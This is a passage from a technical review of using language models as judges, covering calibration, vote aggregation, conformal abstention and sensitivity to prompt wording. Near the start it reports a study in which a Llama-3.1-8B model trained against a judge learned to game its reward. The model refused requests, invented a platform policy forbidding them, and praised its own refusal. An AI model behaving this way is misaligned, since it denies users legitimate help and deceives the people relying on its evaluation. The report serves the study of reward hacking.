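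The judges differed much more when they were used to provide a training reward. Liu and colleagues used the expected rating as the reward for training three other models. The models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect ratings from their own judge but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The rubrics did not prevent it. The models trained with the high-effort reasoning judges also got high ratings from gpt-oss-120b.

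The responses show that this apparent success came from exploiting the judge. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way had learned to refuse requests, invent a platform policy that banned them, and add a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, led to ordinary reward hacking instead. Imitating the reasoning seems to have made the small judges copy gpt-oss-120b's standards more closely, including the weaknesses that a model could exploit.

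Together, the newer results reverse the earlier advice for reasoning models that compare two responses, at least in mathematics, coding and other tasks that need checking. They do not overturn it for expected ratings. Liu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3 models usually gave better ratings with reasoning, but the reference ratings came from a model that also reasoned, which may have biased the comparison towards reasoning. None of these experiments tests whether a reasoning model's rating beats the expected rating from the same model without reasoning.

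### How should repeated verdicts be combined?

Sampling several chains of thought is the direct way to estimate the marginal. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, using reasoning models that could choose either response or declare a tie. They describe the probabilities of the three verdicts as "sharply peaked" once the reasoning is complete, so they used only the vote counts. They collected half of the votes in each response order.

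With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the average accuracy of a simple majority rule over six RewardBench 2 tasks fell from 63% with four votes to 61% with twelve. One possible reason is that an even split, which suggests a tie, becomes rarer as the number of votes grows, so more of the pairs labeled as ties may be given a winner.

A majority rule also ignores the size of the majority. Dadkhahi and colleagues measure it with

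margin = ½ × log( (votes for R1 + 1) / (votes for R2 + 1) )

Suppose a judge votes twelve times and three of the votes are ties. If the other nine split 5 to 4 for R1, the margin is 0.09, and if they split 9 to 0, it is 1.15. The majority rule picks R1 in both cases. The researchers' method converts the margin and the share of ties into probabilities for the three outcomes, using three parameters fitted to labelled examples. It then chooses the outcome with the lowest expected error, counting a wrong winner as twice as bad as confusing a win with a tie, so it can declare a tie when the margin is small.

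This method's average accuracy on the same tasks rose from 68% with four votes to 71% with twelve, and most tasks gained little from further votes. It needed only about 50 to 100 labelled examples. Some of its advantage over the majority rule probably comes from learning how often the labels contain ties. Those ties are somewhat artificial, because the researchers created them by pairing two accepted or two rejected responses, which may still differ in quality.

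A test on Chinese-to-English translation compared the method with eight human raters. For each rater, the researchers used the majority opinion of the others as the correct answer. With two votes, the method was more accurate than four of the raters, and with twelve votes, it was more accurate than seven.

### Which services return token probabilities?

With an open model, a developer can read the token probabilities whether or not the model reasons first. Commercial services return only what the provider allows. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return log-probabilities, so a developer who uses it as a judge can't compute an expected rating from them. It also doesn't accept a custom temperature and has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the developer can't get a direct answer without reasoning.

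Some older OpenAI models return log-probabilities. A user's post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* gives a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities only if the request listed them in a separate "include" field. Otherwise the request succeeded but the reply left them out, so developers would have to check the reply to notice.

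An answer to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface does not yet support log-probabilities, but it doesn't cover Google's own interface. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging the Judges* that Gemini's API did not expose log-probabilities, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 returned the top five. They ran their judges with little or no reasoning. Reports like these go out of date quickly, so the safest way to find out what a particular model returns is to send a test request.

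Reasoning can also undermine the method in *Judging the Judges*, which relies on these probabilities. The method combines the expected ratings of two judges, weighting each judge by 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is that of the judge's distribution over ratings. After a long chain of thought, the variance would usually be close to zero whatever the judge had concluded. In the ocean example, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the weight would be at least 0.97 after either argument, even though the two arguments lead to opposite verdicts and repeated runs would reveal that disagreement.

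When a service returns no probabilities, a developer can't directly read the yes-probability, the expected rating or the log-probability of a response. Probes need access to the model's internal activations. The developer can still use a written rating or verdict, the average of several ratings, the share of "yes" verdicts, or the share of comparisons that a response wins when each pair is shown in both orders. The judge can also state a probability in its reply, but that number needs checking.

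## Can the scores be read as probabilities?

The scores usually can't be read as probabilities without correction. On difficult comparisons, verdicts to which a judge assigns a probability above 0.9 may be right only 60–75% of the time. Rescaling the scores using human labels can correct the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't help if the judge is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

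### How do researchers measure calibration?

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 0.8 confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and plot the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident.

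The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 and gets eight right, and gives another ten with a confidence of 0.6 and gets five right. The table compares the judge's confidence levels with two alternatives for the same 20 verdicts.

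| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.215 |
| 0.65 for every verdict | 0 | 0.228 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.205 |

The judge is right 65% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of zero, although it can't help find the errors. The Brier score penalises this loss of information. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness of the ECE and adds that its value depends on the choice of bins.

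For reference, a judge that always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and one that always gives a confidence of 1 in its choice has a Brier score equal to its error rate.

The AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is 0.5 when confidence is always 0.65, and it doesn't change if every confidence level shrinks toward 0.5.

### The probability of what?

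A probability of 0.8 for R1 could mean an 80% chance that R1 is the correct choice, or that 80% of people would prefer it. The two values should be close for the sky question, since R2 is wrong and most informed readers would reject it. They can differ when two explanations are both correct and differ only in style. If 60% of readers prefer the shorter one, a judge could be 95% sure that the majority prefers it, but the right estimate of the share would still be 0.60.

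Labels from an answer key test whether a score matches the chance of being correct, while single votes from random people test whether it matches the share who agree. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the MT-Bench pairs with unanimous votes. For squared error, they used all 1,814 pairs with the average vote as the target, so a judge did best by predicting that average.

Individual votes also limit how low the Brier score can go. If 60% of people prefer one response, even a perfect prediction of 0.60 gets 0.24 on average when tested against single votes. Brier scores from datasets with different kinds of labels are therefore not comparable.

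### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Landesberg used 490 pairs to compare two ways of getting the probability that response A is better than response B: normalising the token probabilities of "A" and "B", and asking the judge to state the probability as a number between 0 and 1. The table groups the pairs by this probability and shows how often A won.

| Range | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Tokens: average | Tokens: A won |
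|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight every range equally, but most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. Weighting each range by the number of probabilities in it would probably increase the average gap for token probabilities.

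Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in the main tests but doesn't say which model produced either set of probabilities. The two sets may therefore come from different models, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the readouts themselves.

Wang and colleagues' results seem to support using token probabilities. They calculated a graded preference between two responses by dividing the difference between the mean ratings by a term that grows with the spread of the rating distributions. When the model rated the responses separately and without reasoning, this preference had a lower squared error than a plain verdict based on the most probable ratings.

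| Judge and data | Plain verdict | Graded preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.192 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.145 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.142 | 0.104 |

When GPT-4o ranked all six MT-Bench responses in one prompt, using the probabilities instead of the written list also reduced the squared error from 0.168 to 0.133, although accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

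The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared token probabilities with plain verdicts, while Landesberg compared them with stated probabilities. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.30 if it always claims certainty, 0.27 if its confidence is always 0.95, and 0.21 if it is always 0.70. Token probabilities can therefore be better than plain verdicts and still be far too high.

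### Does stated confidence identify the errors?

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested both readouts on the same four open models, using 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. It also averaged the token probabilities over both response orders. The table gives the results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by users who compared two chatbots.

| Judge | ECE: tokens, one order | ECE: tokens, both orders | ECE: stated | AUROC: tokens, one order | AUROC: tokens, both orders | AUROC: stated |
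|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.218 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.207 | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.697 | 0.744 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.483 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.472 |

In 10 of 12 cases across the three benchmarks, stated confidence had a lower ECE than single-order token probabilities, which agrees with Landesberg. But its AUROC was never above 0.502, so it was useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. These judges behaved much like the judge in the worked example whose confidence was always 0.65.

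Averaging over both orders lowered the ECE of the token probabilities in all 12 cases. The paper's text also describes this average as better calibrated than stated confidence in most settings, but its figures show this in only 5 of the 12.

Landesberg's stated probabilities carried information, since A won 12% of the pairs in the lowest range and 76% in the highest. A stronger judge may produce more useful numbers than the models in *SCOPE*, which all date from 2024. A developer should check both the ECE and the AUROC, because a judge that gives the same probability for every pair can still have a low ECE.

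Landesberg also asked for a 95% interval around each rating. The intervals contained the reference value only 74% of the time, so they were too narrow, but their widths were still useful for choosing which prompts to send to the reference scorer. Sending the 25% of prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the gain from the best possible choice of prompts. Choosing prompts by the gap between the top two ratings captured 5%, because that gap was almost always zero.

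### How overconfident are judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain a correct response and a subtly wrong one. They measured confidence in three ways: the number the judge stated, the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority, and the token probability. The table shows some of the results for stated confidence.

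| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 94.5% |

If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3 and GPT-4o had the same average confidence, although Qwen3 was right far more often. Qwen3's lower ECE would then come mostly from its higher accuracy, not from confidence scores that better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

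The other readouts did not fix the poor calibration. GPT-4o's ECE was 47.1% with ten votes and 45.1% with token probabilities. If a judge makes the same mistake in every run, repeated votes make it look certain.

Guessing between two responses should give 50% accuracy, so Mistral-Nemo's 20.3% suggests that the test also counted other results as errors, such as invalid replies or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. That would inflate the ECE of the weaker judges. The results also cover no models newer than mid-2025.

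### What does post-training do to calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. Their evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They found no calibration results in the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is little direct evidence on current models.

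The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, given earlier for DPO, suggests one reason. Training with this penalty adds (reward of A − reward of B)/β to the log-odds of A against B. Suppose that on a group of questions the model can't tell apart, A is right 60% of the time, and a calibrated base model gives it a probability of 0.60. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, training adds (0.6 − 0.4)/0.1 = 2 to the log-odds. The probability of A rises to 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Next-token training doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

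The chat format may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their earlier finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. This could matter when a model judges its own responses.

Training a model to judge has a less consistent effect. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) compared ordinary models with versions fine-tuned as reasoning judges. On pairs with a known correct answer, fine-tuning lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.131 to 0.074 for a 70B Llama model, but raised it from 0.174 to 0.213 for an 8B one.

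### Probes for confidence

Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate whether the judge model's verdict is right, whereas the probes described earlier estimate whether a response is good. The judge generates reasoning, a statement of its uncertainty and a verdict, and the probe takes the judge's internal vector at the last token as input. The training loss is the Brier score, with a label of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

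The training data came from a collection of about 10,200 pairs with human preferences and 12,700 with known correct answers. The table gives the ECE for two of the ordinary judges on new pairs from that collection and on two benchmarks not used in training. "Votes" is the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority.

| Judge and data | Stated | Votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, known answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
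| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, known answers | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was usually the best calibrated, and it needs one run of the judge instead of ten. It did worst on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right. Their high stated confidence happens to match their high accuracy there, while the probe's confidence was too low, probably because it was trained on harder pairs.

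The RewardBench results show that a judge's calibration depends on the dataset. A judge that always reports 90% confidence is well calibrated on pairs it gets right 90% of the time, but badly overconfident on harder ones. A calibration figure from a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the judge will be on a developer's own data.

### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T before converting them to a probability. For example, log-odds of 3.0 give an uncorrected probability of 0.95, but dividing them by T = 2.5 gives log-odds of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. A developer picks the T that gives the highest probability to the labels in a sample of labelled pairs. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred pairs should usually be enough.

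Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied the same idea to written ratings. Their judges rated both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the score s was the average difference in ratings over both orders. They estimated the probability that people prefer the first response as sigmoid(βs), where β replaces 1/T. They set β using human votes on pairs from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

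The fitted β ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 across eight judges, equivalent to a T between 1.7 and 2.8. For Qwen3-32B, the best calibrated of the eight, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. Larger gaps did still predict more agreement with the human vote. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with it 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85% when it was larger than 4 points.

Regression onto human scores can also correct a rating that is too high or too compressed. The simplest version fits

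human score ≈ a + b × judge's score

to responses that people have already rated. With an illustrative a of −3 and b of 1.1, the sky explanations' expected ratings of 8.25 and 7.40 become 6.1 and 5.1. Kargi and Salinas mention *Quantitative LLM Judges*, which aligns a judge's scores with human scores by regression after the judging is done, and LLM-Rubric, which predicts human ratings from a judge's answers to several rubric questions. These methods need human ratings for a sample of responses, whereas temperature scaling needs only a preferred response in each pair.

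Any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves best-of-n selection unchanged, apart from ties. Landesberg fitted rising curves to the scores of five judges. The pooled correlation with the reference labels rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible best-of-4 gain fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the regression changed the order and raised the share by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but it lowered accuracy on untied pairs by 3.7 points.

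Temperature scaling also can't remove position bias, so it should follow swap averaging.

### Letting the judge abstain

Conformal methods use a labelled sample to find a confidence threshold, accept the verdicts above it and send the rest to a person. The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it tends to be higher when the verdict is right.

*SCOPE* limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong to a chosen rate α. It averages the probability of A over both orders and measures how far the average is from 0.5. For each possible threshold on this distance, it adds up the accepted verdicts in the labelled sample, counting −α for each right one and 1 − α for each wrong one. It uses the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or less.

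With α = 0.10, accepting w wrong verdicts requires at least 9w + 10 right ones. For example, 40 wrong verdicts require 370 right ones, an error rate of 9.8%. The 10 extra right verdicts allow for the possibility that the next, unseen verdict is wrong. If no threshold qualifies, the judge abstains on everything.

Badshah and colleagues set each threshold on 1,000 human-labelled pairs and tested it on another 1,000, excluding ties. The table shows the error rate when the judge decides every pair from one presentation order, followed by the share of pairs *SCOPE* accepts at α = 0.10.

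| Judge | MT-Bench: errors / accepted | RewardBench: errors / accepted | Chatbot Arena: errors / accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% / 24.6% | 24.3% / 59.4% | 24.9% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% / 50.4% | 15.0% / 89.2% | 22.1% / 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% / 50.2% | 12.0% / 98.3% | 21.9% / 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% / 54.3% | 13.4% / 93.5% | 19.8% / 58.3% |

The error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Accepting any verdict with a raw token probability above 0.9 worked much worse. On MT-Bench, the 7B judge's verdicts passed that threshold for 91% of the pairs, and 25% of those verdicts were wrong.

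A stricter error limit can exclude almost all pairs. With α = 0.05, *SCOPE* accepted 1.8% of the MT-Bench pairs for the 7B judge and 7.2% for Llama. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones. It holds only on average, so the error rate can exceed the limit on some topics if it is lower on others.

### Which score works best with a threshold?

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores in a similar system. Four open models wrote replies to 300 conversations, and the researchers labelled all 1,800 pairs of replies. They used half the conversations to set the threshold and the other half to test it. The table compares the difference between the replies' log-probabilities, the judge's stated confidence, and the normalised token probability of a direct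 comparison.

| Score | Emotional support: accuracy / accepted | Social chat: accuracy / accepted | Comprehension: accuracy / accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response log-probability | 83.4% / 79.4% | 64.7% / 38.9% | 70.2% / 54.7% |
| Stated confidence | 76.9% / 74.7% | 64.1% / 39.0% | 66.2% / 44.7% |
| Preference probability | 87.3% / 81.5% | 65.4% / 34.6% | 72.0% / 46.3% |

Accuracy here covers all pairs, including those on which the judge abstained. The preference probability was the most accurate in all three settings. With the log-probability, the system accepted more of the social chat and comprehension pairs, but its error rates there were 11.8% and 13.5%, above the 10% limit.

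The log-probability also did poorly when a model scored its own writing, since a model gives high probability to text it would write itself. On emotional support, the log-probability's accuracy dropped from 83.4% to 64.3%, while the preference probability's stayed about the same.

The 10% limit is weaker here than in *SCOPE* because Cheng and colleagues count accepted errors as a share of all pairs, including those on which the judge abstained. With the preference probability, accepted errors made up 10.3% of the social chat pairs, but the system accepted only 34.6% of them, so about 30% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A developer who wants to trust the accepted verdicts needs the limit that *SCOPE* uses.

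Combining several judges increased the number of accepted pairs. When one model judged each pair with three different prompts and random seeds, a majority vote raised the share of social chat pairs accepted from 34.6% to 49.5%. Different models are harder to combine because their confidence scales differ, so a threshold that suits one model may exclude another's votes. Cheng and colleagues first find a threshold for each model, then scale all the thresholds by a common factor until the combined vote meets the limit. This method accepted 46.2% of social chat pairs, compared with 36.4% for a vote with one shared threshold.

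### From verdicts to leaderboard ratings

Overconfident verdicts also distort leaderboards. Chatbot leaderboards usually report Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose 64% of people prefer model X's responses to model Y's, which gives X a 100-point lead. If a judge usually sides with the majority and picks X in 80% of comparisons, X still ranks above Y, but its lead grows to 241 points.

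Kargi and Salinas found this stretching with all eight of their judges. They estimated the ratings of 55 models, leaving out each model's human votes in turn. When they fitted the ratings to plain wins, losses and ties, the results differed from the human ratings by 45.9 points on average. Using sigmoid(βs) in place of the verdicts reduced the difference to 17.9 points and hardly changed the ranking.

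They then used a conformal method to put an interval around each rating. For each of 27 models with known human ratings, they divided the error in the judge's rating by that rating's standard error, which they estimated by resampling the comparisons. To get a 90% interval for a new model, they multiplied the 26th smallest of these 27 ratios by the standard error of the new model's rating, then extended the interval that far on either side of the rating.

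Over repeated splits, the intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time. They were typically 74–143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132–261 points when the ratings came from plain verdicts. Even a 75-point interval is too wide to separate close competitors, since a 75-point lead corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons.

The new model needs only comparisons scored by the judge, but the earlier models also need human votes, both to fit β and to measure the judge's errors. The intervals also depend on the judge making the same kinds of errors on the new model as on the earlier ones. If the judge favours the new model more, for instance because they belong to the same family, the interval may miss the human rating more often than the stated 10%.

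## How much do the scores change when the prompt is reworded?

Rewording a judge model's instructions without changing the question changes about 18% of its ratings on a five-point scale and 3–6% of its choices between two answers, beyond the changes caused by ordinary noise. Most of the changed ratings move by one point, and the judge's overall agreement with people stays about the same. Averages over token probabilities should be steadier than written ratings, but most of the evidence comes from written answers.

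### Separating wording from noise

As with swapped responses, noise alone can change a verdict after a researcher rewords the prompt.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two sources of disagreement. They write two versions of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and give each version to the judge twice with the same text. Their measure is

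change in agreement = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats

Suppose a judge calls R2, the ocean explanation, a good response with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. One answer under each wording will match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Two answers under the same wording match with probability 0.82 for the first wording and 0.52 for the second, or 0.67 on average. Rewording therefore changes agreement by 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09. Of the 42% disagreement between the two wordings, 33 points are noise, so comparing only the two wordings could overstate the effect of rewording.

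In general, if p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings, the expected change is

−½ × sum over k of (p_k − q_k)²

The same shift in probability has a much larger effect when the judge's answers have no random noise. If rewording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4, the formula gives −0.04 when the judge samples its answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the formula gives −1, because the judge always says "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second.

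Noise can therefore make a judge look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, software that sent it 50 items at a time and gave no control over the temperature. On ratings of coherence, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 0.998 to 0.684 in the harness. The measured loss from rewording also fell, from 0.206 to 0.124. For this reason, the researchers exclude any result where agreement on repeats is below 0.90, which removes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

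### Ratings change more than choices

The current version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark first posted in April 2026, has 880 items with human labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, all but one at a temperature of 0.

| Task | Answer | Judges counted | Agreement lost | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Check a statement's accuracy | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
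| Choose the better response | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The last column gives the result of testing whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss the researchers consider important. They group the judges by the company that trained them, because models from one company share data and methods and tend to have the same weaknesses. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba. Treating all the judges as independent would shrink the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and all four tasks would pass the test. The researchers chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so the test is less strict than one with a threshold fixed in advance.

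Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. The reduction averaged 58.6% across judges. The remaining loss is about a third larger than the loss for accuracy.

A coarse scale prevents some changes and also hides others. If rewording lowers the probability of "A" from 0.95 to 0.55, a judge at temperature 0 still answers "A", and the measure shows perfect agreement. The small losses for choices between two answers therefore don't prove that the underlying preferences are stable.

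The loss also varies widely between judges. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. Larger models didn't consistently lose less within the Qwen3 family, where the 32B model lost more than the 14B model on relevance (0.036 against 0.004) but less on preference (0.027 against 0.050). A small loss doesn't mean a judge is good, since a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings loses nothing.

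Some of the disagreement may come from the format of the replies, because the measure counts an unusable reply as a disagreement and some of the wordings did not require a single letter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unusable reply to 33% of the relevance prompts in one half of the pairs and 12% in the other. No one independently checked that the instructions in each pair call for the same judgment, but the researchers print all 20 instructions so that readers can decide for themselves.

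Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review. Its code contained 75 fixed items that the paper said came from existing benchmarks. The correct response always came first in the paired tasks, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One instruction about accuracy asked whether a text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes" and made consistent judges look inconsistent. That version tested three judges from one company and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The researchers retracted this claim after testing 25 judges.

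### What other changes to the prompt do

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used more repeats on fewer questions. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of responses to ten questions, with 20 runs for each of two prompt templates. Switching templates changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question.

Some of the five changes may be due to chance, because the responses were deliberately close in quality. If a judge picks one response 60% of the time, two sets of 20 runs with the same wording would have opposite majorities about 19% of the time.

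In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the question the same and changed the format of the five-point scale. They reversed the list of score descriptions, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table shows the share of ratings that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

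| Judge | List reversed | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

These figures include noise because Li and colleagues did not repeat the original prompt for comparison. The temperature was 0, but the judges wrote feedback before each rating, and that feedback can still vary between runs. When reversing the list changed GPT-4o's rating, the rating moved by 1.2 points on average.

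The format changes had little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the usual format, 0.584 with the list reversed, 0.563 with letter grades and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as a reversed list, but the benefits are small and vary between judges. For example, Roman numerals lowered DeepSeek-V3's correlation from 0.534 to 0.518.

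Unlike the other prompt changes, adding a reference answer gives the judge new information. References marked 5 generally improved agreement with human scores, so many of the changed ratings in the last column are probably corrections. References marked 1 to 4 moved the ratings of DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges toward the reference's score.

Even trivial edits can matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos, line breaks or synonyms to rating prompts. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Here it separates the quality of a response from the behaviour of a prompt:

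P(rating of k or higher) = sigmoid( α × (θ − β_k) )

Each response has a quality θ, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own thresholds β_k, which are higher for a stricter prompt, and its own α, which is higher when the ratings follow quality more closely.

To measure consistency, Choi and colleagues calculate how much θ varies among responses that received the same rating. They average this variation across the ratings for each of the four versions of a prompt. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean and accept values up to 0.10. GPT-4o scored 0.05 or 0.06 on three qualities of summaries but 0.29 on coherence, and none of the seven judges met the standard on every criterion. The method tests whether ratings group responses equally tightly under each version, so it doesn't measure how many individual ratings changed.

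More detailed instructions often made the ratings more consistent. GPT-4o's value for the naturalness of dialogue, where lower means more consistent, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned before rating. But adding reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini's ratings less consistent on all five dialogue criteria, and its value for naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

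### Can rewording change which model wins?

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested five judges on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Five runs of the same prompt at a temperature close to 0 had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa is 0.40 in the paper's results table, although its text gives 0.24. Raising the temperature to 0.7 without changing the prompt lowered kappa to 0.39, so a common temperature setting can change verdicts about as much as rewording does. Ten human annotators who worked from the same set of wordings had a kappa of 0.80.

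Despite these differences, no wording was reliably more accurate. On the three datasets with public human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the default wording's. Many individual ratings changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out over a dataset.

Score changes from rewording don't always cancel out when the systems being compared are close. Subasic and colleagues ranked four language models under each wording, using 100 samples per task. The ranking never changed on one set of dialogues. On answers to factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18, and three of the four rewordings produced a different winner. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to last.

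The judges' ratings on SQuAD were among the most consistent in the study, so unstable ratings are unlikely to explain such a large effect. The four models were probably almost equally good at the task. If two models differ by one or two correct answers in 100, a few changed ratings can reverse their order.

### Which readout is most sensitive to wording?

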